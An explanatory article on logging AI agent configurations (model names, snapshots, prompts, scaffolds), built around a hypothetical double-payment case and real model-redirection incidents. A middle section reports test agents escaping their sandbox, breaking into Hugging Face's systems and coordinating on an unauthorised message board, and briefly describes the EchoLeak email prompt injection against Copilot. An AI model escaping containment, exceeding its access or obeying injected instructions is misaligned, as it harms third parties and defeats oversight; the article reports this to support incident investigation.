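# Recording Model Versions, System Prompts and Scaffold Configuration in AI Agent Logs

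## What an agent's configuration is and why a record needs it

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps. Some of the text the model produces is requests to use a tool, such as a database or a payment system. Code around the model carries out each request and returns the result to the model, and this continues until the task ends.

An agent's configuration consists of the model and its settings, the instructions, the tool descriptions and the code around the model. People choose these before the agent starts work, and their choices can make the same model behave very differently in two agents. The agent's log records events such as messages, tool calls and results. The configuration record is the part of the log that holds the configuration in use during those events, including the code version.

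### One run of an invoice agent

In a hypothetical case, a furniture maker uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The furniture maker is the operator, the organisation that puts the agent to work and is responsible for its use. The software firm that built the agent is the agent developer. The agent runs on a language model that a third company, the model provider, serves over the internet. Sometimes a single company fills more than one of these roles.

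On a Tuesday in March, the agent pays invoice 4471, for €8,200 of timber, twice in a single run. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from the first model call to the last action.

The run begins in the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. This is the code that assembles the model's input, runs the tools and controls when the work continues or stops. The scaffold first fetches the system prompt, the instructions that a developer or provider places before the user's input. Here the developer wrote it as a template, with gaps for the date, the operator's name and a payment limit, and included an instruction to settle every due invoice before the end of the day. The scaffold then adds the tool definitions, each with a name, a description and a parameter schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts. The agent has three tools, for reading invoices, looking up a payment's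 status and paying invoices. The payment tool is described only as paying an invoice and returning a confirmation or an error. Finally, the scaffold adds the user's input, a request to pay whatever falls due today. Once it has filled every gap and joined the pieces, it has the rendered prompt, the exact text that goes to the model.

The scaffold sends this text to the provider along with a model name and some settings. The name may identify a snapshot, which is a fixed version of the model that usually carries a date or version number. It may also be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer snapshot, so the same name can refer to different models in different months. Sampling settings, such as temperature, top-p and seed, control how each next token (a word or piece of a word) is chosen. Reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

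The model requests payment of invoice 4471, and the scaffold passes the request to the bank, whose system is running slowly. After thirty seconds, the limit the developer set, the scaffold stops waiting, adds an error to the earlier text and calls the model again. The bank completes the payment a few seconds after the timeout, but the model, given the error, requests the same payment again. This time the bank responds at once. The model's closing message lists invoice 4471 as paid, and the run ends.

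A log of events would show two payment calls with an error between them, which could have several explanations. The developer may have cut the waiting time from two minutes to thirty seconds the week before. Someone may have added the instruction about the end of the day, which made a second attempt more likely. Somebody may have shortened the payment tool's description and removed a warning that a payment can go through even when the call returns an error. The provider may have moved the alias to a snapshot that repeats failed calls more often. Or nobody changed anything, and this configuration produces a double payment once in a few hundred slow afternoons. The repair needed, and the company that has to make it, depend on which explanation is correct.

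### Three uses of a configuration record

**Finding the cause.** The furniture maker needs to compare the configuration of Tuesday's run with those of earlier runs in which a slow bank did no harm. The contents must be readable so that she can notice that a sentence has disappeared from a tool description. Exactness matters less, because the missing sentence gives her a lead even if nobody recorded the seed. But a difference is not proof of the cause. If the developer changed the waiting time and the system prompt in the same release, the records alone will not show which change was responsible.

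**Reconstructing the run.** To tell them apart, the investigator has to run the agent again, which requires a much more detailed record. She needs the exact rendered prompt of both model calls, the model snapshot behind the alias, the settings, and the scaffold code itself. A version number for that code helps only if someone kept the code. She also needs the recorded tool results, so that a stand-in for the bank can return the recorded error without triggering a third payment. Even a complete record does not contain the model, so she cannot reconstruct the run if the provider has retired the snapshot.

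A fault that occurs only some of the time may take many reruns to reproduce. If the configuration produces a double payment with probability *p* in each rerun, the probability of seeing none in *n* reruns is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that occurs once in 200 runs, 200 reruns would miss it about 37% of the time, and it takes about 600 to reduce that to 5%. The investigator therefore reruns the second model call many times and counts the double payments, then restores the missing warning and repeats the test. A clear fall in the count is much better evidence of a cause than the difference between two files.

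**Checking that the system that acted is the one that people tested or approved.** Suppose the furniture maker's finance director approved the agent in January, after a trial on 300 old invoices. To find out whether the agent that paid twice is the one that passed the trial, she needs a record from the trial, a record from Tuesday, and a rule for comparing them. The template, tool definitions, snapshot, settings and scaffold version ought to match. The rule should leave out the rendered prompt, which changes daily because it contains the date.

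This comparison doesn't require reading the contents, so it could use a hash, a short fixed-length value computed from the data. It shows only whether the two configurations are the same. An agent that matches the approved one may still pay twice if the trial included no slow bank, and a mismatch may be due to nothing more than a corrected typing error. But a mismatch does establish that the January results are for a different configuration, and that someone has to argue, rather than assume, that they still apply.

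### Which information bears on which cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, worked out what investigators would need to know after an agent causes harm. They borrowed from safety-critical fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from the practices of an organisation to the error of an individual. Their version of the chain has three parts:

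- **System factors** are problems in an agent's development and in those parts of it that stay the same across uses. They cover training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompts and scaffolding.
- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular deployment or task. They cover the definition of the task, the tools, and the information that the agent uses or needs.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues mean this as a label for observable behaviour and do not claim that an agent has a human-like mind.

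Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the system and the context. The double payment can be explained at all three levels. The cognitive error was that the model misunderstood a missing answer as a failed payment. The contextual factors were that the bank was slow and the tool's description lacked detail. The system factors were the thirty-second limit and the instruction about the end of the day.

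An agent's configuration includes both system and contextual factors. The system prompt and scaffold count as system factors, while the instructions for a tool count as context, though the same developer may have written all of them. Ezell and colleagues accept that the distinction is blurry and advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a fix. That is sensible for analysis, but the categories can't be used to decide what to log.

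They also drew up a table that links kinds of information to the causes they help identify. Reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers), the model's responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps help identify all three groups of causes. Logs of scaffold components help identify system factors, and a tool's identity and version help identify contextual ones. Seeds, version and temperature share a row that is linked to all three groups and marked as useful mainly for reconstruction. That mark fits a seed better than a version, because an exact version also lets investigators group incidents that come from the same system, as Ezell and colleagues point out.

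Much of this information is sensitive, so they separated what belongs in an incident report from what developers and operators should keep and hand over on request.

| Kind of information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with timestamps and identifiers |
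| System | Exact model and system version; links to public documentation; non-sensitive settings such as temperature and seed | Internal documentation; a change log for each new model version, including changes to scaffold code |
| Tools | Identity, version, possible actions, instructions for use, access requirements | Instructions the agent received and how it received them; calls, results and errors; the tool's state before, during and after use |

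For the scaffold code itself, and for deeper access to the model, they proposed secure access programmes in cases severe enough to justify them.

Under this division, the incident report normally omits the full system prompt because the prompt is part of the activity log. Tool instructions are split between the report and the log. If the furniture maker followed the scheme, its report could link to the bank's public manual for the payment service, while the one-line description that the model received would stay in the retained files. The fault may lie in that description, so an outsider with only the report would probably miss it.

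Logs are also kept for a limited time. Ezell and colleagues suggested a default retention period that developers extend when an investigation needs it, and noted that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. A furniture maker that reconciles its accounts each quarter could discover the double payment after the log had been deleted. The templates, tool definitions and settings contain little personal data compared with the messages, so there is less reason to delete them as soon.

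The scheme rests on examples and on practice in other industries. Ezell and colleagues did not measure how often each item settles a question, but they applied the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. They could tell from public advisories that the scaffold had failed to filter the malicious input, but they could not determine its design or limits. They said an investigator would still need the intermediate prompts and the change logs for Copilot's defences, among other things.

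### What the Hugging Face incident reports disclose

A much larger incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a software vulnerability. Agents in these tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published a separate analysis the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave their lengths as 37 and 91 pages.

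OpenAI identified two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells, and an unnamed research model for internal use, which drove most of the intrusion. It described the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and collaboration between agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that the research model made up about 95% of the agents and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%, though METR could not rule out a small contribution from other models. OpenAI redacted some of the context on how it had trained and used the research model.

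GPT-5.6 Sol was configured differently in these tests from the way it is in OpenAI's product. It ran with reduced safeguards and without the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work. It also ran without OpenAI's production system prompts and without "auto-review", a second model that checks risky tool calls before the scaffold executes them. A log entry that recorded only the model's name would have shown none of these differences. Some agents also had far larger reasoning budgets than those in OpenAI's products, and OpenAI found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the unauthorised message board on which they coordinated. OpenAI redacted the budget figures from METR's report.

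Both reports describe the prompts. OpenAI called the system prompts in its evaluations of research models "lightweight, generic". According to METR, the task instructions restricted each agent to one intended vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. METR also said that agents on the message board received requests from other agents and may have taken them for instructions. Even a complete configuration record would miss these requests because they occur during a run, so only a full activity log would capture them.

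After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task, then swapped in a production scaffold and system prompt. In preliminary results, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline. If this holds up, the parts around a model can greatly affect its behavior. However, OpenAI changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so the result does not show which of them mattered. OpenAI also attributed the production scaffold to ChatGPT in one passage and to Codex, its coding agent, in another, and neither passage identifies the model tested.

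METR's investigators could look for causes in about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but they could not query the research model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers had no access either. METR therefore could not test whether the model would have behaved differently with a different prompt. OpenAI also said plainly that the system that acted was not the one customers use, but an outsider cannot check how far the two differed without the text of both prompts and the version of both scaffolds.

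## Recording which model answered

The invoice agent sends a model name with every call. That name is the easiest to log, but it only determines where the request goes first. A gateway, a cloud platform or the model provider may then pass the request to a different model, often without any error. For every call, an investigator therefore needs both the model name the agent requested and the one returned with the answer.

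### From a name to a served model

Some agents send their requests through a gateway, a service between the agent and one or more model providers. If one provider is down, the gateway can try another (failover). Fastly's *AI Runtime Control Sessions* documents the log of one such service. The log has separate fields for the provider connection the agent originally requested and the one that served the session. It has only one model field per session, so if the backup provider serves a different model, that field can't hold both names. An investigator may still find both names in the raw requests and responses, which Fastly also keeps.

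The request then reaches the company that runs the model, which may be the model's developer or a cloud platform that resells it. Microsoft, for example, offers OpenAI's models through Azure. Platforms can use their own names for models, so the log should also include the platform. The same name can refer to different models on two platforms owned by one company, as happened with Google's Gemini models in 2025.

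Next, the provider looks up the name. If it is an alias, the model it refers to depends on the date. Google pointed the alias gemini-flash-latest at gemini-3-flash-preview on January 21, 2026, and at gemini-3.5-flash on May 19, according to the Gemini API release notes (Google, 2026). If the invoice agent had used this alias that year, the finance director's trial in early January, the double payment in March and an investigation in June would have involved three different models, though nobody at the furniture maker or the software firm had changed anything.

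Google hasn't used "latest" consistently either. The alias on the Gemini API pointed to a preview model in January. On Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, the auto-updated aliases always pointed to the latest stable model, according to a 2025 Google Cloud migration guide.

A request that names a specific model version can still be answered by a different one. On October 8, 2026, Google announced that it was routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, and those for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. Neither of the replaced models was a preview, and Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash only eight weeks earlier. An agent that requested gemini-3.7-flash in September and again in November would get answers from two different models.

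Sometimes the developer doesn't name a model. In November 2026, Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default model for its ready-made Antigravity agent, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of software announcements. Any developer who relied on the default then got the new model.

The content of a request can also affect which model answers it. Providers run classifiers that check requests for misuse, and when one flags a request, the provider can refuse it or let a more restricted model answer. In an agent, this might affect one call out of fifty. Later calls would go back to the requested model but build on the substitute's answer, so the agent would seem to get worse for no reason.

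One model name per run is therefore not enough. The invoice agent called its model twice, about half a minute apart. If a gateway had switched providers in between, the model that repeated the payment would not be the one named at the start of the log. With both names on both calls, the investigator can narrow the search:

- If the requested name has changed since the January trial, someone changed the agent.
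- If the requested name is the same and the returned name is different, the change came from the gateway, the platform or the provider.
- If both names are the same, any change in the model must lie in something that the name does not cover.

Software can give conflicting names for the model in use. In a forum post titled *Incorrect gemini-2.5-pro-exp-3-25 model listed or running*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that the tool listed one Gemini model but showed a later one as running.

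### How Google redirected a dated model

The best-known case of a model name being redirected is gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, which Google released as a paid preview on April 4, 2025. On May 6, Google released a successor, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, and pointed the old name at the new model. It announced the redirect near the end of its launch post and told developers that they didn't need to do anything. Willison (2025), who maintains a plug-in for using Gemini models, had rushed out an update to support the new name before he read that part of the post.

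Other developers found out from their own results. One reported in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* (2025), a long thread on Google's developer forum, that they had requested the March model and received unusable answers that broke off early. They spent hours looking for a fault in their own code. The explanation was in the response metadata, which listed a model version ending in 05-06.

A developer with the username H_Express had opened the thread to object to the redirection. H_Express accepted that Google could change or remove preview models without notice, but argued that developers take a date in a model's name to mean a fixed snapshot. Researchers who tested "03-25" after May 6 would unknowingly publish results for the wrong model. According to H_Express, the maintainers of Aider, a coding benchmark, had found an error in their published cost figures for the March model and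 could no longer rerun it to correct them. H_Express asked Google to restore the model or, if that was impossible, to promise to redirect only names containing "latest" and never dated ones.

Some replies defended Google, pointing out that a preview is by definition unfinished and shouldn't be expected to be as stable as a finished product, and that Google had advised against using it in production. That is a fair answer to a developer who built a business on the March model, but someone reading a log a year later would still attribute the May model's behaviour to the March model if the log recorded only the requested name. Another developer said that an outage would have been better, since it would at least have been obvious.

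The March model had not disappeared altogether. A reply in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) explained that Google had not redirected gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, an experimental version with the same date. Google soon paused free access to it on the Gemini API. H_Express then reported in the same thread that the paid preview name still reached the original model on Vertex AI, after comparing outputs, token probabilities and token counts at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The preview and experimental names gave identical results on Vertex AI, and the May model gave completely different ones. H_Express did not post the data, but the test was sensible and didn't rely on the name in the response.

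Google replied in the thread after eight days, saying it would take the developers' views on dated models into account but promising neither thing they had asked for. A month later it did give advance notice that it would retire the May model, setting the date for June 19 in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice* (2025). Developers replied that repeating their baseline tests on a new model would cost them thousands of dollars, and Google postponed the date. On June 26 it redirected both preview names to the finished model, gemini-2.5-pro. Even then, one paying customer noticed only that the output had got worse and resembled the finished model's, and had to ask on the forum, in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, what had happened.

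A developer who never edited the model name would have reached a series of different models over eight months, which the dates in Google's release notes make it possible to reconstruct:

| From | What gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 reached on the Gemini API |
|---|---|
| April 4, 2025 | The March model |
| May 6, 2025 | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 |
| June 26, 2025 | gemini-2.5-pro |
| December 2, 2025 | Nothing, because Google scheduled the name's shutdown for this date |

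### When a name identifies a system

Ristea and Mavroudis proposed a vocabulary for discussing when a safety claim about a named system still applies to whatever the name later refers to (*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, 2026).

Let *I* be the set of identifiers, such as model names, and *S* the set of system configurations. A **resolution** is a mapping *r* from *I* to *S* ∪ {⊥}, where ⊥ means that the identifier maps to no configuration. The resolution is **stable** for an identifier *i* over a context *C* if *i* maps to the same configuration for every observation in *C*. The context can be a period of time, a region, a group of users, or a combination of these. An identifier that is stable in one context may be unstable in another.

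In the Gemini case, let *i* be gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25. If *C* is the Gemini API in April 2025, the table gives one model, with no sign of instability. If *C* is the Gemini API from April to June, the name resolves to three models, so the resolution is unstable. It is also unstable if *C* is a single day in mid-May that covers both the Gemini API and Vertex AI. After a real shutdown, the name resolves to ⊥ and the request visibly fails. After a redirection, the name resolves to a different member of *S* and the request does not visibly fail.

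Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim **bound** if the name it uses is stable across the context in which people will rely on the claim and leads to something, and **unbound** otherwise. Suppose the finance director concluded in January that the agent pays each invoice once, and the model behind the name changed in February. Her conclusion may still be true of the system she tested, but nobody can identify that system from the name in her report. When the agent pays an invoice twice in March, she can't tell whether her trial was poor or the system has changed.

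The word "configuration" is broad here. Ristea and Mavroudis include every part that may materially affect the behaviour under test, and most of those parts lie on the provider's side. An outsider sees only the outputs, the metadata that the provider returns, and the public documentation. That limits what an agent developer can put into a log:

| Layer behind the name | What the agent developer can record | What only the provider can record |
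|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers learned in training) | The names requested and returned | The weights that the machine loaded |
| The provider's own prompts | Their text, if the provider publishes it | The text in force for this request |
| Classifiers and safety filters | Refusals, and any notice of a filter | Versions, thresholds, and whether a filter fired |
| Inference settings | The values the agent sent | Defaults for values it left out, and any overrides |
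| Serving software and hardware | The time, platform and region of the call | Software version, type of chip, and routing |

A developer who runs a model with published weights on their own machines can record everything in the right-hand column. Everyone else depends on the provider, which can change the model substantially without renaming it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable and withdrew it within four days. The model kept the label GPT-4o, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still held.

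### A test of OpenAI's fingerprint field

OpenAI's Chat Completions API returns a field called system_fingerprint with each answer, which lets developers see some of these hidden changes. In its documentation, OpenAI describes the field as an identifier for the backend configuration that served the request, and advises developers to treat a change in it as a sign that the underlying system has changed.

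Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field works as a stable reference. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints from six OpenAI model names (two aliases and four dated snapshots), 11,600 for each. Each measurement consisted of 100 identical requests with a temperature of zero and a fixed seed, all sent from one account at one network address. They deliberately varied only the time, so any variation in the fingerprint had to come from OpenAI's side.

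| Model name | Type | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

None of the six names had anything like a single fingerprint. Ristea and Mavroudis concluded that the field can't be a stable reference for claims about a model, and that dated names don't correspond to a constant serving configuration.

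The conclusion about the field is well supported. A changed fingerprint means that something in OpenAI's serving system differed between two calls. It could be new weights or merely another group of machines, and OpenAI does not publish exactly what the field covers. The figures also limit how much can be learned from a mismatch. If each fingerprint *i* has a share *p*ᵢ of calls, and the largest share is *m*, then two calls picked at random have the same fingerprint with probability Σ*p*ᵢ², which can't exceed *m*. For gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the model name whose fingerprint varied least, *m* is 18.8%, so at least 81% of random pairs of calls to it over the two months would have different fingerprints.

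If OpenAI didn't change that snapshot's weights during the test, two different fingerprints in a log are only weak evidence that the weights differ. Even if new weights always produced a new fingerprint, a mismatch would multiply the odds of new weights by at most 1/0.812, or about 1.2. For gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, the factor is at most 1.1. Calls made within the same minute may match more often, but an investigator comparing January with March is comparing calls made weeks apart.

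The conclusion about the configurations is harder to accept in full. By Ristea and Mavroudis's definition, a resolution is unstable only if it leads to *materially* different configurations. They counted fingerprints but did not report whether the model's answers changed with them. Their test therefore doesn't show whether a snapshot served by 37 slightly different groups of machines behaves the same on all of them for a furniture maker's purposes.

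An unchanged fingerprint is somewhat more informative. OpenAI attached the same label to both calls, so the same backend probably served them. But OpenAI might introduce a new classifier or provider prompt without changing the label, and even an identical backend can give two different answers to one prompt.

The fingerprint field could still help an investigator identify the snapshot behind a logged alias, provided that somebody was collecting fingerprints from the dated names at the same time. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which is 88% of those seen under the alias, and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which said the alias pointed to the August 2024 snapshot. For gpt-4.1 and its April 2025 snapshot, the overlap was 156 fingerprints, or 70% of those seen under the alias.

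By May 2026, OpenAI's reference documentation marked the fingerprint field as deprecated, meaning that OpenAI discourages its use and may remove it. The newer Responses API also lacked the field, so an agent built on that API had no fingerprint to log. As replacements, Ristea and Mavroudis suggest attestation, in which the provider's hardware certifies the configuration it ran, and repeated tests of the model's behaviour from outside.

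### Retired snapshots

How long an investigator can rerun a recorded snapshot depends on the provider's retirement policy. As of June 2026, Google's *Gemini deprecations* defined a deprecation as an announcement that support for a model has ended and it will soon be shut down. After the shutdown, the model is turned off and its name no longer works. The page listed the earliest possible shutdown dates, and Google promised advance notice of the exact dates.

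Google has often kept a model name working while changing the model behind it. It shut down gemini-3-pro-preview on March 9, 2026, and pointed the name at gemini-3.1-pro-preview. In October, it announced in a single release note entry that it was deprecating Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash and rerouting their names.

Google repeatedly changed its plans for gemini-2.5-pro. In June 2026 it listed October 16 as the earliest shutdown date. On September 18 it said that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them until further notice, but only to customers who had actively used them before. On November 2 it deprecated gemini-2.5-pro. It announced that from December 1 it would send requests for that model to gemini-3.8-flash, which no longer accepts the same sampling settings.

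Under the September 18 restriction, an outside investigator with a new account could not have queried gemini-2.5-pro, even though the furniture maker's agent might still have been using it every day. She would have had to run her tests through the operator's or the developer's account.

Retirement dates can also depend on the platform. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user pointed out that Google listed no shutdown date for the model on the Gemini API but listed October 20, 2026, on its cloud platform, and asked whether this was a documentation error or a difference in policy.

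OpenAI separates aliases from snapshots more clearly. Its documentation presents dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as fixed versions and states which one an alias currently points to. Ristea and Mavroudis object that customers cannot verify that these versions are fixed, because the date fixes only the public name and the provider can still change the rest of the serving configuration. The date still helps an investigator by ruling out the most common source of confusion, an alias that has moved.

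Once a snapshot is gone, an investigator has several options, none of them as good as a rerun:

- **Look for the model on another platform.** This worked for the developers who found the March Gemini model on Vertex AI. She should check that it really is the same model, for instance by sending it prompts from the old log and comparing the answers.
- **Ask the provider for access.** A provider may have kept the weights after it stopped serving them, though METR could not get access to OpenAI's research model after the Hugging Face incident.
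- **Test the successor.** If the newer model also pays twice when the payment tool returns an error, the fault probably lies at least partly in the scaffold or the tool description, which the developer can repair. If it doesn't, she has learned little about the old model.
- **Work from the log.** The recorded prompts, answers and tool results still show what the agent did and in what order. She can also compare them with other runs that have the same returned name, to see how often a slow bank led to a second payment.

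She also has to log the returned model name in her own tests. Suppose that in November 2026 she rebuilds the invoice agent from a perfect record of a September run and requests gemini-3.7-flash. Every call succeeds, but gemini-3.8-flash answers them all. If she sees no double payment in 600 reruns and doesn't check the returned name, she may conclude that the fault was a rare accident, when she has tested a different model.

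Deprecation notices are therefore useful to operators as well as programmers, because they set a deadline for any test that needs the old model. The operator has to find the fault before then. The furniture maker reconciles its accounts every quarter, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was replaced eight weeks after its release.

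## Detecting model changes the provider does not announce

Suppose the invoice agent's log records the same model name, both requested and returned, for the January trial and the double payment in March. The provider may still have changed what it serves under that name without announcing it, through a deliberate update, a switch to a cheaper version of the model or an accidental server fault. Two incidents from 2025 show how much a customer could have learned from a log.

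### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI regularly retrains the models in its chat product, ChatGPT, without renaming them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o there in about a year. After the excessively agreeable update of April 2025, the model validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o covered several configurations:

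| Date | What ChatGPT users reached under the name GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Until April 24 | The earlier version |
| April 24–25 | Either version, while OpenAI rolled out the update |
| April 25–27 | The update |
| Late April 27 to April 28 | The update with a revised system prompt |
| April 28–29 | Either version, while OpenAI reversed the update |
| Afterwards | The earlier version |

A user's dated ChatGPT transcripts would all show the same model name. If the user had repeated their questions on May 1, they would have gotten answers from the earlier version, and comparing these with answers from mid-April would not have revealed the update. Only answers saved during the few days it was live contain any trace of it.

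Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the update was available only in ChatGPT on the day of its release, so an agent that called GPT-4o through the API was probably unaffected. An agent that used the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` may be an exception, because OpenAI had updated that alias along with ChatGPT in March (Willison, *GPT-4o update*, 2025). A log therefore needs to identify the product as well as the platform.

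OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that day that the update improved the model's intelligence and personality. But OpenAI later admitted that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes lacked detail. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had also missed the problem, and only some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

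OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) include one such notice, for a May 28 change to the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API. The model kept its name, so a customer can match the notice to logged answers only by date.

### Anthropic's server faults of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some answers from its Claude models worse. On Anthropic's own API, they overlapped for about a week:

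| Fault | Models | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in) | Sonnet 4 | From August 5; Anthropic began the fix on September 4 and completed it by September 16 | Worse answers |
| Misconfigured servers using Google's TPU chips | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 at the latest | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors in code |
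| A compiler bug in the step that selects the next token | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From August 25 or 26; Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12 | The most probable token sometimes dropped out |

Anthropic does not say which model name its API returned with these answers, but a customer's log probably contained the usual one, because none of the faults replaced the model. A search of the recorded answers would have easily found the stray characters and dated that fault to within a day or so. The misrouted requests would have been much harder to spot, because they produced ordinary text of lower quality.

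The misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-ups too. This affected fewer agent runs than independent routing of each call, which at the 16% rate would have put at least one misrouted call in about 83% of ten-call runs. However, the affected runs were bad from the first misrouted call onwards. An investigator would have seen a few poor runs among normal ones with identical configuration records.

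Logging the platform also helps rule out faults. The TPU misconfiguration and the compiler bug did not affect Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, which also serve Claude. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. If the log shows that a run used Vertex AI, all three faults are very unlikely to explain a change in its behavior.

Users began to complain about Claude's degraded output in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to see. Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) reported on September 12 that the company had found the causes. This was over a month after the first fault began,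 so customers who wanted to know sooner had to test the model themselves.

### Log-probability tracking

A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary before selecting one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, known as log probabilities, along with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap test for model changes that uses these values. A change to a model usually affects all its weights, so it should shift the log probabilities for almost any prompt, even one unrelated to the change.

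Their prompt is the single letter "x", and they request only one token in reply. They can't simply check whether the log probabilities are equal on two dates, because the numbers fluctuate slightly between identical requests. They therefore send the prompt *N* times in each period and compare averages:

1. List every token that appears in any of the responses. If a response lacks one of these tokens, use the lowest log probability in that response for it.
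2. For each token *i*, calculate its average log probability in the first period, *a*ᵢ, and in the second, *b*ᵢ.
3. Average the absolute differences over all *n* tokens: *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.
4. Mix the responses from both periods, split them at random into two groups of *N*, and recalculate *S*. Repeat this many times.
5. The *p*-value is the share of random splits with an *S* at least as large as the real one. A small *p*-value means that chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

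Here is an invented example with four responses in each period and two tokens:

| Token | January responses | January average | March responses | March average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.51, −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.60, −0.62, −0.61, −0.61 | −0.61 | 0.10 |
| "Hi" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.05, −1.03, −1.07, −1.05 | −1.05 | 0.15 |

*S* is (0.10 + 0.15)/2 = 0.125. There are 70 ways to split eight responses into two groups of four. Only the real split and its mirror image give 0.125, and all the others give less than 0.08, so *p* is 2/70, or about 0.03. At the usual 5% level, the investigator would conclude that something had changed, although "Hello" is still the most likely token and a reader would probably notice no difference in the answers. With three responses in each period, the smallest possible *p*-value would be 2/20, so even a perfect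 separation would not be significant at the 5% level.

To test this method, Chauvin and colleagues created 290 altered versions of five open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They retrained the models slightly, deleted some of their weights or added random noise to them. They then compared their method with two others. One checks for changes in accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test. The other, Model Equality Testing, was developed by Gao, Liang and Guestrin and compares whole answers.

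The AUC measures a test's quality as the probability that the test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

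The costs assume that the tester sends every prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. The AUC figures come from comparisons with ten answers per prompt on each side, so a real test would pool answers from several hours.

Log-probability tracking is far cheaper, but it is uncertain whether it is better overall than the algebra questions, because the intervals overlap. Its advantage is clearer for small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions needed a deletion of about 6% and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a form of retraining that changes the weights very little.

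### What hourly probes found

Chauvin and colleagues then sent the "x" prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints from 10 providers. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They collected over 1.7 million responses and found 37 suspected changes, at 29 endpoints and 7 providers. That is about 0.86 changes per endpoint per year.

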